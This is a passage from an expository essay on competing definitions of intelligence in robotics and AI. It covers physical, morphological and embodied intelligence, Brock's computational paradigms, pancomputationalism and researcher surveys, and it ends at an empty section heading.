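A run produced about ten generations and 4,000 bodies, and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. The copies inherited nothing their parents had learned, so any advantage they had over their parents came from the body.

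Gupta and colleagues ran this in three environments. One was flat, another had random hills, steps and rubble, and in the hardest, the animal also had to push a box across similar ground to a target. They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, such as patrolling, climbing a slope and handling a ball.

The bodies from the box environment did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The bodies from rough ground beat the flat-ground ones on five of the six tasks that tested agility or stability, but did about equally well on the two that involved moving objects. When the researchers cut the training to a fifth, the flat-ground bodies fell further behind on every task.

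Learning also became faster from one generation to the next, although the program selected bodies only for their performance at the end of training. Within ten generations, the average time a controller needed to reach a set level of fitness fell by half. In one line of descent on flat ground, the eighth-generation body performed twice as well after training as its first-generation ancestor, and it matched the ancestor's final performance in a fifth of the time. Citing a correlation, Gupta and colleagues suggest that selection favoured bodies that were stable and used little energy for their mass, and that such bodies are easier to learn to control.

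The experiment supports the idea, suggested earlier by the MIT walking robot with a single body, that good mechanics make a controller easier to learn. It resembles Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, but he compared learners, while Gupta's group compared bodies using the same learning method. The scores still depend on that method and on the eight tasks. The rough-ground bodies had no advantage in moving objects, so a different choice of tasks would change the size of their lead.

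Other researchers use the same name for a different quantity. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) presents morphological intelligence as a new concept and measures it by the "learning delta", a robot's speed after learning minus its speed before. If one body goes from 1 to 6 centimetres per second and another from 5 to 8, the second is faster both before and after learning, but the first has the higher delta, 5 against 3. A body that moves well under an untrained controller can therefore score badly on this measure, even though passive walkers are impressive because they move well with little control.

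The learning delta may not measure the body alone. A later study, *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, includes a control experiment in which every new robot inherited its parent's controller but got a random body. The delta still rose over the generations, although less steeply than when the bodies evolved. Better bodies cannot explain the rise in the control experiment, because those bodies were random.

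### Structures that adapt by themselves

Engineers also applied the word "intelligence" to objects that are not agents. Khaheshi and Rajabi (2022), in *Mechanical Intelligence (MI)*, proposed the name for a field that looks for mechanisms in nature that adapt automatically and builds them into structural parts. Most adaptive structures need sensors, feedback and control systems, which make them heavy and expensive. An insect's wing changes shape a great deal in flight without relying on these or on flight muscles inside the wing. Its stiff veins meet at flexible joints, which bend under the force of the air until small spikes stop them, making the wing stiffer. The shape of the joints determines how far the wing bends and where.

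Researchers have used the same principle to make kites that change their stiffness with the wind speed and drug capsules that collapse under pressure. *Basal complex*, a later study of insect wings, describes a part near the wing's base that arches under load. The researchers copied it as a set of links and pins and suggested using the design in turbine blades and aircraft wings.

Mechanical intelligence requires only that a structure adapts, which is less than Sitti's definition requires. Khaheshi and Rajabi's examples from nature include the scales of pine cones, so a pine cone would qualify even off the tree. They propose no measure, and their argument would lose little if they called these structures "adaptive" instead of "intelligent". But the label is easy to apply, since an engineer can check whether a part changes shape usefully without a control system.

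Khaheshi and Rajabi saw their idea as a complement to embodied intelligence and to work like Sitti's, which they called "physical artificial intelligence". So in 2022, engineers could use this phrase for intelligence that a designer builds into a body independently of any brain.

### Embodied AI and its border with robotics

Meanwhile, researchers in computer vision and machine learning revived the word "embodied" for a different purpose. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) defines embodied AI as the study of intelligent agents that can see or use other senses, talk, listen, act, and reason about the long-term consequences of their actions. It contrasts these agents with "passive" AI, which labels images or transcribes speech without affecting the input it receives next.

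The definition describes what the field aims for more than what a system must do to be included in it. In PointNav, one of the field's standard challenges, a simulated robot has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or declare that it has arrived, and it never has to talk or listen.

Deitke and colleagues argued that embodied AI is its own research area, not a part of robotics. They pointed out that some embodied systems, such as augmented-reality glasses, are not robots, and that much of robotics is unrelated to making machines intelligent. They also wrote that embodied AI can leave out the details of low-level control. In ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent receives instructions in ordinary language and picks up an egg by issuing a "Pickup" command, which succeeds if the agent is close enough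 and looking at the egg. Brooks's robot Herbert, by contrast, needed sensors along its arm and a light beam between its fingers to pick up a soda can.

These differences of emphasis don't settle which field a given project belongs to. A researcher who buys a robot arm with a working controller and writes software to plan its tasks is working in both fields. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) bases a similar distinction on the claim that embodied AI "mainly focuses on high-level interactions".

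PointNav also shows that a simulation can leave out much of a task's difficulty. In 2019 the agents had a sensor that gave their exact position, and the best one scored 0.948 on a scale where 1 means always arriving by the shortest path. In 2020 the organisers removed the sensor, made movement and vision unreliable and changed the robot's dimensions. The winner reached the target only 28 per cent of the time. A year later the best agent reached it 96 per cent of the time, so the harder version was solvable, but the 2019 score had been little evidence of that.

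In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) argue that even the real robots in this line of work are "only weakly embodied" and inherit some problems of symbolic AI. Symbolic programs did well at chess, where the state of the world is discrete and directly accessible, but theorem-proving methods never met early hopes for them in robotics. An agent that picks up an egg with a single reliable command is only loosely coupled to its surroundings.

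### What companies and governments mean

The chipmaker NVIDIA has made "physical AI" one of the best-known of these terms. NVIDIA's *What Is Physical AI?* describes it as enabling autonomous machines, such as factory robots and robotaxis, to perceive, understand and perform complex actions in the physical world. An NVIDIA blog post (2024, since updated) says that warehouses, factories and "visual AI agents" can also have physical AI, so a fixed camera that watches a warehouse floor can be part of it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in a broad definition, because it sells a computer for each of the three stages into which it divides the work: training a model, testing it in simulation and running it on the machine.

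The start-up Physical Intelligence, which uses Sitti's exact phrase as its name, says it develops "foundation models and learning algorithms" for robots. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on very varied data and can then adapt to many tasks.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) presents a single model that controls many kinds of robot. The company trained it on recordings from different robots, videos of people and attempts by earlier models. Some of these attempts were slow or clumsy, so the company labelled the data for speed and quality. A user can then ask for a fast, good performance and still benefit from what the model learned from poor attempts. Instructions can also include a picture of how the scene should look after the next step.

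In one test the model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data included laundry folding only by a much smaller robot that moves quite differently. It succeeded as often as human experts with an average of 375 hours' practice at steering robots by remote control. They had folded laundry with the small robot but were trying the large arms for the first time. The test is good evidence that the skill transferred, though people who had practised on the large arms might have done better.

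Results were weaker when the company told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. With only that instruction, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company searched the training data for similar examples and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some material in a public dataset. The company could not say exactly where the model had learned what an air fryer is, so it would be hard to answer Chollet's question of how much relevant experience the system had.

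In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its models to other firms. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows customers' robots at work and reports that most of them ran on models hosted in the cloud. These robots send their data and receive their actions over the internet, and some customers had connection problems. Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that investors were discussing a valuation of about $20 billion.

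Chinese policy uses the older term, "embodied intelligence" (具身智能). On 28 February 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a national system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence. English reports translate the term differently, although "embodied AI" and "embodied intelligence" have separate definitions in English. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) uses "embodied AI", while SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* translates the Chinese term literally.

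China's national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence has six parts. According to Huanqiu's news report *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026), the part on "brain-like and intelligent computing" covers the "large and small brain" of embodied intelligence, including data and model training. Torsos, arms, legs and hands come under a separate heading. This division is practical for an industry in which different firms make software and limbs, but it separates computing from the body, which the embodied intelligence researchers of the 1990s and 2000s wanted to study together.

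The ministry has also approved a standard for testing embodied intelligence, which came into force on 1 June 2026. *具身智能领域首份行业标准发布* (Liu, 2026) reports that the standard covers the test environment, the library of tasks, the procedure and the calculation of scores, in simulation and on real machines. A common procedure lets buyers use the scores to compare products but, as with Boring's IQ tests, does not establish what property the scores measure.

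*人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, an official planning form for training robots in workplaces, shows what "embodied intelligence" covers in practice. The form offers a choice of humanoid, four-legged and other robots, on legs or wheels. Its worked example is a factory job in which people plug high-voltage test cables into battery packs. A robot should recognise the plugs and sockets at least 98 per cent of the time, position a plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed in 99 per cent of attempts. These requirements all concern results, so a factory could meet them with a better gripper, a better neural network or both.

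### How "physical" changed its meaning

These labels lead to very different judgements of the passive walker and π0.7. The walker has legs but no computer, while π0.7 is a neural network that can run in a data centre far from the arms it moves.

| Label | Passive walker | π0.7 folding laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical intelligence (Sitti) | Yes, its legs do the work of a controller | No, the network is CI |
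| Neural intelligence (Sitti) | No | No, its neurons are artificial |
| Morphological intelligence (Gupta and colleagues) | No score, since it has no controller to train | Applies to the arms, not to the network |
| Mechanical intelligence (Khaheshi and Rajabi) | Yes, it recovers from small pushes by itself | No |
| Embodied AI (Deitke and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Physical AI (NVIDIA) | No | Yes |

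Sitti used "physical" to describe what the intelligence consists of, such as springs, joints and materials. Companies use it to describe what the intelligence is for, which is acting in the physical world instead of on text or images. Both are ordinary uses of the adjective, and the companies may well have arrived at theirs without knowing Sitti's. But the term now covers nearly opposite machines, because it refers both to functions that need little or no central computation and to systems in which a central network does most of the computation.

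In the folding test, one network could control a robot it had never folded with. The company considered this a success because it suggests that the skill does not belong to a particular body. Physical intelligence in Sitti's sense cannot move between robots in this way, because it lies in physical parts, such as springs, that cannot be copied like software.

Bodies still affect how well such a network performs. Physical Intelligence describes the industrial arms as hard to steer because they are heavy and their grippers are imprecise. The network had to fold the shirts with a different strategy from the one in its training data. Sitti's approach would be to look for a gripper that adapts to cloth by itself. Gupta's method could then test whether the network learns folding faster with the new gripper than with the old one.

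## Whether these definitions can be reconciled: Brock's proposal of 2024

Oliver Brock, a roboticist at the Technical University of Berlin, fears that terms such as "physical intelligence" and "embodied intelligence" are turning the field into a "Tower of Babel". He argues that the existing labels mark no real boundary, and he wants researchers to drop them and describe everything that produces intelligent behaviour as some kind of computation.

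### The shadow of dualism

Mind-body dualism is the belief that mental processes are not physical and so are distinct from the body. Brock mentions Plato, Aristotle and Descartes as its forerunners. A dualist can hold that a decision to lift an arm happens in an immaterial mind, which then somehow moves the arm. Most scientists today are materialists, who think that every process, including thought, consists of interactions between pieces of matter.

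Brock does not accuse roboticists of believing in immaterial minds. What he calls the "shadow" of dualism is a habit of dividing an agent into a brain that thinks and a body that does something else, much as dualists divided mind from matter. His argument against the labels goes like this:

1. The labels rely on a division between brain and body. Sitti, for example, assigns computational intelligence (CI) to the brain and physical intelligence to the body.
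2. Brain and body are both physical, and so is a computer's processor. The word "physical" therefore fits all of them.
3. A processor computes because of the way its materials are arranged in space. That arrangement is its morphology, so "morphological" fits a processor as well as a robot's hand.
4. Every intelligence needs something physical to run on, so "embodied" fits every intelligence.
5. Brain and body share nearly all the functions that matter. The retina, for instance, begins to process an image before any signal reaches the brain, and memory works only because the senses have already filtered what comes in.
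6. None of the labels marks a real boundary, and physical intelligence turns out to be the same thing as intelligence.

This shows that the words are badly chosen, but they may still mark a real distinction. Nearly every petrol car contains electric motors, yet the term "electric car" still marks a real difference in what turns the wheels. Brock himself accepts that the brain and the rest of the body work on different physical principles.

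Sitti also has a partial defence against the charge of dualism. Because an octopus has neurons in its arms, he distinguished neurons and processors from other mechanisms regardless of where they are in the agent. Brock objects to distinctions based on location, but he doesn't discuss the octopus. When he translates physical intelligence into his own terms, he makes almost the same distinction as Sitti, separating analog, mechanical and morphological computation from digital and neural computation. The defence is only partial because Sitti also writes, without qualification, of CI in the brain and physical intelligence in the body.

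### Five machines under the labels

Brock's other complaint, that the labels make no sense together, does not depend on dualism. The table applies the labels to five machines, including one of Theo Jansen's wind-driven beach machines and a soft robotic hand with air-filled silicone fingers. In *Surprisingly Robust In-Hand Manipulation*, Bhatt, Sieler and colleagues (2022) programmed the hand to turn a cube without sensing it.

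| Label | Passive walker | Jansen machine | Chess program | Soft hand | Language model on a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI (Sitti) | No | No | Yes | Barely, it replays stored settings | Yes |
| CI (IEEE society's list) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Physical intelligence (Sitti) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Neural intelligence (Sitti) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Neural intelligence (Brock) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
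| Embodied intelligence | Doubtful, it has no sensors | Yes, though it has no brain | No | Doubtful, it does not sense the cube | No |
| Morphological intelligence (Gupta and colleagues) | No score | No score | No score | Not measured | No score |
| Mechanical intelligence (Khaheshi and Rajabi) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Embodied AI (Deitke and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Only if it acts through a robot or simulated body |

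The chess program has CI under Sitti's definition but not under the engineers' list. The passive walker is a standard example in research on embodied intelligence, although a strict reading of the field's definition excludes it.

Brock would also change every "No" in the row for embodied intelligence, since he holds that nothing can be disembodied. Ma and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They grant that a computer occupies space, but regard its physical form as irrelevant to the computation, because replacing the hardware with another computer gives the same result.

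Both statements can be true. Brock is asking whether an intelligence needs a physical form, while Ma and Narayanan are asking whether it needs a particular one. A language model can move to another server and give the same answers, but the soft hand's program would be useless on a stiff hand with motors. This difference between the two machines remains even if Brock is right that everything is embodied.

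### Computational paradigms

Brock's replacement is the computational paradigm, a way of computing that exploits one kind of physical process and has its own methods of design and programming. He lists six:

| Paradigm | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | A chess program on a processor | General and easy to program | Does little in parallel |
| Analog | A circuit whose voltage follows the same equation as a swinging weight | Fast, and works directly on continuous quantities | Imprecise and tedious to program |
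| Quantum | Factoring a large number on a quantum computer | Search | Not yet generally usable |
| Mechanical | The governor on a steam engine | Copes with an uncertain world without calculating the uncertainty | Hard to reprogram |
| Morphological | A springy foot that settles on uneven ground | Corrects small errors by itself | Hard to reprogram, and the body and controller need joint design |
| Neural | A brain or a trained neural network | Finds patterns in data | Needs a lot of data and energy |

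Brock thinks all six paradigms can probably compute the same things in principle, and that their differences are practical. Even planning a path for a simple shape among simple obstacles can be extremely hard in the worst case, yet animals find their way around obstacles all the time. He therefore wants to know which paradigm can solve the cases that arise in practice with reasonable resources. Computer scientists have a detailed theory of which problems suit which kind of digital machine, but Brock knows of nothing similar for the other paradigms.

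Some of Brock's objections to the old labels also apply to his new ones. He criticises the old labels for overlapping, but his own paradigms overlap too. He describes mechanical computation as a form of analog computation, and morphological computation as a narrower kind of mechanical computation. An artificial neural network normally runs on a digital processor, so it belongs to two paradigms at once. He also argues that morphology cannot be a dividing line, because every computation results from the morphology of something, yet he keeps "morphological" as the name of a paradigm.

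Overlap does less harm here, because Brock expects one agent to use several paradigms and does not need to assign each machine to only one. His terms also describe a mixture better than the old labels, which lead to an argument about whether the soft hand's intelligence is physical or computational. Brock can instead say which part of the work each paradigm does.

### How a soft hand turns a cube

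The hand has 16 actuators that a computer can inflate separately. To program it, Bhatt and colleagues laid a cube on its fingers and adjusted the air with the sliders of a music mixing board while they watched the cube move. They saved the settings at 13 moments, and a computer then replayed them in order, with a smooth transition from each to the next. They expected the replay to fail because nobody was correcting it by eye any more, but it worked. The main steps are these:

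1. The little finger rises and keeps the cube near the middle and ring fingers.
2. The thumb and ring finger clamp the cube from opposite sides.
3. The ring finger curls while the thumb uncurls, which spins the cube. The thumb and ring finger then act as walls that stop it after a quarter turn.
4. The thumb pushes the cube against the ring finger, which straightens it.
5. The fingers shift the cube back to roughly where it started, ready for the next turn.

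The program receives no information about the cube, so it cannot correct errors in the cube's position. The fingers correct them by pushing and giving way. A cube that lies too far to one side meets a finger and slides back, so most steps narrow the range of positions the cube can be in. In 33 successful trials, a 4.5-centimetre cube started at points spread over almost its own width and ended up following nearly the same path.

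Bhatt and colleagues then used the same settings for seven objects, including a cylinder, and for cycles lasting from 0.8 seconds to over a minute. The hand turned a Rubik's cube 140 times in a row before dropping it. It could not turn spheres or pyramids, and it failed if the cube started too close to the fingertips.

In Brock's terms, mechanical and digital computation share the responsibility for turning the cube. He prefers this to the common description, that the hand "offloads" computation from the program to the fingers, which suggests that the program had the work first. The division also explains why the hand is more versatile than a passive walker. The hand's elasticity handles contact with the object, while changing the settings gives it a new skill. *RBO Hand 3* (2022), which describes the hardware, reports that the same hand can perform all 33 grasp types in a standard classification.

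It is less clear that "computation" is the right word for what the fingers contribute. The 2022 study of the hand, which Brock co-wrote, uses the word inconsistently. In one demonstration, a wooden ring keeps twisting between thumb and index finger after the program has stopped changing the air. The study presents this as morphological computation, but soon after calls such use of springy material a "computation-free alternative". The study's explanation holds with either term, because walls, friction and elasticity explain why the cube stays on course.

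### Whether everything is a computer

If elastic fingers compute, it is hard to name a physical system that doesn't. Pancomputationalism is the view that all physical systems compute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes two main versions. In the unlimited version, any sufficiently complex system performs a vast number of computations, perhaps all of them. In the limited version, each system performs one or a few, and objective facts about the system determine which.

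The unlimited version depends on complete freedom in labelling physical states. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees. Someone could label 10 and 12 degrees "0" and 11 and 13 degrees "1". The rock would then have gone through the sequence 0101, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. One objection is that the sun causes the changes, not the rock's earlier states. In the evening the same rock at 10 degrees would get colder, but the circuit always turns a 0 into a 1.

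The limited version avoids this problem, but under it rocks and hurricanes still compute in the same sense as laptops. The theory that thinking is a kind of computation then seems to explain much less. Defenders reply that the explanation depends on which computation a system performs, and that a brain and a rock perform very different ones.

Brock finds pancomputationalism helpful because it treats neurons and springs equally. To keep the term "computation" meaningful, he applies it only to processes that are useful to the agent in question, so gas clouds in a distant galaxy do not compute anything for a robot on Earth.

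This excludes the galaxy but almost nothing inside the robot. A screw in a walker's hip and the friction under its feet both contribute to its walking. If both compute, then "computes" means little more than "helps". Brock adds that a process must belong to a recognised paradigm, but his description of the mechanical paradigm covers "in principle, all of physics". He also states the restriction in different ways. In one passage a process must be useful and deliberately included, while in another it need only affect the agent. A loose screw that makes a robot limp meets the second condition but not the first. No process in an animal meets the first condition either, because nobody deliberately included it.

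A blog post, *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, suggests a better defence. It argues that even if many computational descriptions are true of the same system, there can be principled reasons for choosing one. An engineer could describe the soft hand as a computer because this makes it easier to divide a task between fingers and program. Brock's vocabulary would then be justified if it helped engineers build better robots. He reports that his group has built robust, award-winning systems with a vague version of one of his principles, but this doesn't show that calling the mechanics "computation" contributed to their success.

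### Does a governor compute?

The steam-engine governor has become a test case because a computer could do the same job by measuring the engine's speed, calculating a response and moving the valve. Müller and Hoffmann wrote in 2017 that the governor nevertheless "is not a computer". They worried that saying "this is a computational process" would be pointless if it meant only "this is a process".

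Müller and Hoffmann follow a stricter account of computation, in which a computer needs a user who puts a problem into physical form, lets the physical process run and reads off the answer. A slide rule meets this definition, but a governor doesn't, because nobody reads an answer off it. Their best example of a body that does compute comes from reservoir computing, in which an input signal disturbs something with complicated motion, such as a bucket of water or a silicone octopus arm. A simple program trained to interpret the resulting movements then turns them into an answer.

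Brock replies that it is implausible to call a function computation when electronics carry it out but not when balls and levers do. He holds that the governor and its electronic replacement both compute, in different paradigms. But different kinds of process can have the same result. Miłkowski (2018), in *Morphological Computation*, gives the example of obstacles that keep rocks from rolling down a hill. A shovel or heavy rain could remove the obstacles, but it would be odd to say that either computes.

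Miłkowski also denies that computation requires a user. He imagines a computer-guided nuclear missile that kills everyone who could observe it, and finds it absurd that its guidance system would stop computing at that moment. He asks instead whether the system responds to a signal that could take another physical form. An electronic thermostat can receive its signal as a voltage or as light in a fibre and still control the boiler. A passive walker has no such signal, because its gait depends directly on gravity and its own parts.

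This test probably favours Brock on the governor and his opponents on the walker. The position of the governor's balls indicates the engine's speed, and an electrical connection could carry that information to the valve instead of the linkage. The soft hand is a mixed case, because its settings could be stored in many forms, but its fingers have to push the cube, which a signal cannot do. Miłkowski adds that a computational description is unnecessary if an ordinary physical description predicts a system's behaviour equally well, which seems true of the fingers.

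Brains and bodies can also be described in the same terms without calling everything computation. Hoffmann and Müller, in *Simple or complex bodies?*, recommend the theory of dynamical systems, which uses equations to describe how a system's state changes over time. The same kind of equation can cover a leg, its controller and the ground, which offers much of the unity that Brock wants. Neither this approach nor the word "computation" explains what makes any of them intelligent.

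### Three suggested principles

Brock regards intelligence as a subset of all computations, and researchers still have to find the properties that distinguish this subset from the rest. He wants to look for them in the mechanism rather than the behaviour, because the same mechanism can behave in endlessly different ways as its surroundings change. He describes this as a partial return to the early AI view of intelligence as symbol manipulation. He offers three candidate properties as speculation.

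The first is the use of several paradigms. All animals with brains combine neural and mechanical computation, but no animal has a brain without a body, so this cannot show that intelligence needs both. Brock concedes that one paradigm might be enough. It is also unclear whether a language model counts as purely digital or as both digital and neural.

Brock calls the second "diverse, active component interaction". Software engineers usually keep the connections between components few and fixed, so that a fault in one does not spread to the others. Brock thinks this makes a system brittle in new situations, where components may need information that nobody planned for them to exchange. One of his examples is an experiment in which biologists grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail. The eye's nerve connected to the nervous system, and the tadpole began to respond to light reaching the new eye.

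Brock's other examples include cells that assemble proteins from reusable pieces of genes. Plant cells do this too, so the principle may be a better description of life in general than of intelligence. Brock could accept this, because he allows for intelligence in cells and genes, but the principle would then exclude very few living things.

The third property is that computation takes place in both the agent and its environment, preferably in the same paradigm. A hand and a cube are both mechanical, so each can act on the other directly. Brock suspects that embodied agents are robust because of this match rather than because they have bodies.

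If so, an agent could have the same advantage without a robot body. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, stores files as its memory, writes its own tools and earns money by selling software. The model and its surroundings are both digital, so it appears to satisfy Brock's third principle. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding, a consistent link between symbols and things outside them, and that digital surroundings can provide it.

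### Why the proposal cannot rank machines

Brock writes that his view "cannot be called a definition because it is still missing important information". He leaves open whether each principle is necessary, sufficient or neither, and he does not weight them. Counting how many principles each machine satisfies would rank the soft hand above a chess program, because the hand uses two paradigms and shares one of them with the cube, while a chess program uses one paradigm and normally has tightly separated components. Yet the hand cannot detect whether it is holding anything, and the program beats every human at chess. Brock does not suggest such a count, but he offers no other way to compare the two.

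Brock's distinction between cognition and intelligence still relies on behaviour. He suggests that cognition concerns algorithms and representations, while intelligence concerns how computations "produce behavior that solves problems and achieves goals". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Researchers would need a standard like this anyway to decide which mechanisms to study, because they must identify some intelligent agents before they can find out what those agents' mechanisms have in common.

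Paradigms are more useful for comparing designs for a single task. OpenAI had earlier trained a neural network to turn a cube in a five-fingered robot hand. The Berlin group's soft hand needed only 13 stored settings, which suggests that mechanical computation makes the task much easier to program. It does not make the soft hand more intelligent, and OpenAI's system later manipulated a Rubik's cube, which has moving parts.

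AI researchers were still divided over computation and embodiment in 2026, when Ma and Narayanan described two broad camps. One camp treats intelligence as information processing that can run on any hardware, and the other holds that an intelligent agent must interact with the real world. Some researchers have tried to combine the two views. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) builds on Bennett's theory of Pancomputational Enactivism, which describes intelligence in terms of embodied layers of abstraction.

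Ma and Narayanan, who do not cite Brock, also try to reconcile the definitions. They take five established ones, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and argue that an agent satisfies all of them if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. Their argument works fairly well for definitions that list abilities. But Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency of learning, and two agents can both have all four properties even if one needs a thousand times as much practice as the other.

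## Why researchers have not agreed on one definition, 2018 to 2026

Ma and Narayanan looked for common ground among existing definitions. Other researchers have asked their colleagues what they mean by "intelligence" and found a good deal of agreement about what it involves, but much less about which machines have it.

### What surveys have found

Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, presented the first results of a survey that they hoped would help create "a unified message on the goal and definition of A.I." They recruited people from several professions, partly through open invitations such as CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, so people who already cared about the question were probably overrepresented. The computer scientist Pei Wang noted in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the survey identified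 hundreds of definitions.

Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared how AI researchers and policymakers define AI. The study sorted definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they judge machines against humans or against an ideal, such as correct logic or success at a set goal. Of 86 researchers, 65 per cent preferred an example definition that used an ideal standard, while 57 per cent of the definitions in policy documents compared machines with people. This difference is only a tendency, since one of the ideal-standard examples offered to researchers came from the European Commission. Of the 40 policy documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it.

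Krafft and colleagues worried that comparisons with people would shift regulators' attention from technology already in use to hypothetical machines. This concern was more persuasive in 2019 than in 2026, when millions of people use programs that can hold a conversation.

The most detailed survey is by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. It collected responses from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Most were academics in Europe and North America. The survey listed ten criteria, drawn largely from Legg and Hutter's collection. Respondents marked which criteria mattered for their own use of "intelligence" and which they thought systems such as ChatGPT lacked.

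| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

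The choice of criteria did not differ significantly between research fields, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign of consensus. The percentages overstate that consensus, because respondents could tick the same word and mean different things by it. The survey described adaptability as handling new environments and tasks, and generalization as handling new data and situations, so two of the three most popular criteria are nearly the same. Some answers are also hard to interpret. For example, 47 per cent of respondents did not mark embodiment as something ChatGPT lacks, although it has no body. Another 86 people began the survey but did not finish it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about intelligence.

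Respondents used similar criteria but reached different verdicts. About 71 per cent said the language-model systems of the time were not intelligent, including 77 per cent of senior researchers, but about 56 per cent of students said they were. When respondents picked intelligent things from a list, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. These verdicts are out of date because the systems are now two years old, though the answers about what the word means should be less dated. Most respondents (62 per cent) also thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

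### Carnap's criteria and Wang's definition

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which summarise how people use a word, from working definitions, which state what a researcher is trying to build or explain. A survey can supply a dictionary definition, but someone has to propose and defend a working definition.

To judge working definitions, Wang borrowed four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used them in 1950 to clarify "probability":

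- Similarity: the definition should fit most of the ordinary uses of the word.
- Exactness: it should draw a clear boundary, without relying on other vague words such as "mind".
- Fruitfulness: it should lead to useful research, such as general laws or designs for machines.
- Simplicity: it should be as simple as the other three allow.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* explains the method with Carnap's example of fish. People once used the word for most sea animals, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales and is less similar to ordinary usage, but much more fruitful. Carnap thought it made sense to call such a replacement more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but not similar enough to ordinary usage.

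The criteria can conflict, and Wang accepts that each researcher decides how much weight to give them. Two researchers can therefore apply all four correctly and still choose different definitions.

Wang defines intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The second half of this definition means that the system has limited processing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need an answer in time, and that the tasks may be about anything. For example, a taxi driver who finds a road closed does not know which side streets are clear and has no time to consider every route, but can use experience of similar streets to make a reasonable choice.

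Wang uses "adapt" to mean that a system draws on its past experience to deal with the future during its own lifetime. This excludes the evolution of a species, which some computational intelligence researchers had counted as adaptation. The word also refers to the attempt rather than the result, so a sensible adjustment still counts as adaptive if it makes things worse because the future turns out to be unlike the past.

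For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an instinct in an animal or a predetermined procedure in a computer. By his definition, a chess program that looks ahead by fixed rules has no intelligence, however well it plays. By Legg and Hutter's, it would have a little, because it wins. Wang says that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently. He gives no rule for comparing two systems when each is better in a different respect.

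### Objections in the 2020 journal issue

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of replies to Wang in 2020. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Wang's definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of either, like a bee that navigates by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of its own movements. A "Fragile Genius" does something brilliant but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of symphonies who cannot reliably find food or clothes. They wanted the definition to give more weight to solving difficult tasks.

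The composer is the weaker example. There is no known procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer is working with insufficient knowledge in Wang's sense. Wang can also answer the bee example, because he applies his conditions to a system's whole situation and not to a single task like navigation. But Crosby and Shevlin also imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. Wang has to deny that this expert is intelligent, which conflicts with how most people use the word.

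Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, objected that Wang's definition fails his own test of exactness. Readers need about two and a half pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources", and "adapt to its environment" does not by itself imply anything about beliefs, actions or tasks. This is a fair criticism of the definition's wording but a less fair one of the underlying idea, which the explanation makes more precise.

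Other replies questioned what Wang had defined. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that Wang had defined intelligence but not AI. He considered the result a theory of intelligence and proposed defining AI as "computational cognition". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, discussed John McCarthy's older definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which mkschleg quotes in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*. Under this definition, the chess program's calculations count towards intelligence but a passive walker's legs do not, unless one accepts Brock's view that legs compute. Even Thórisson (2020), whose title, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, keeps most of Wang's wording, qualified the definition.

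### Three proposals from 2026

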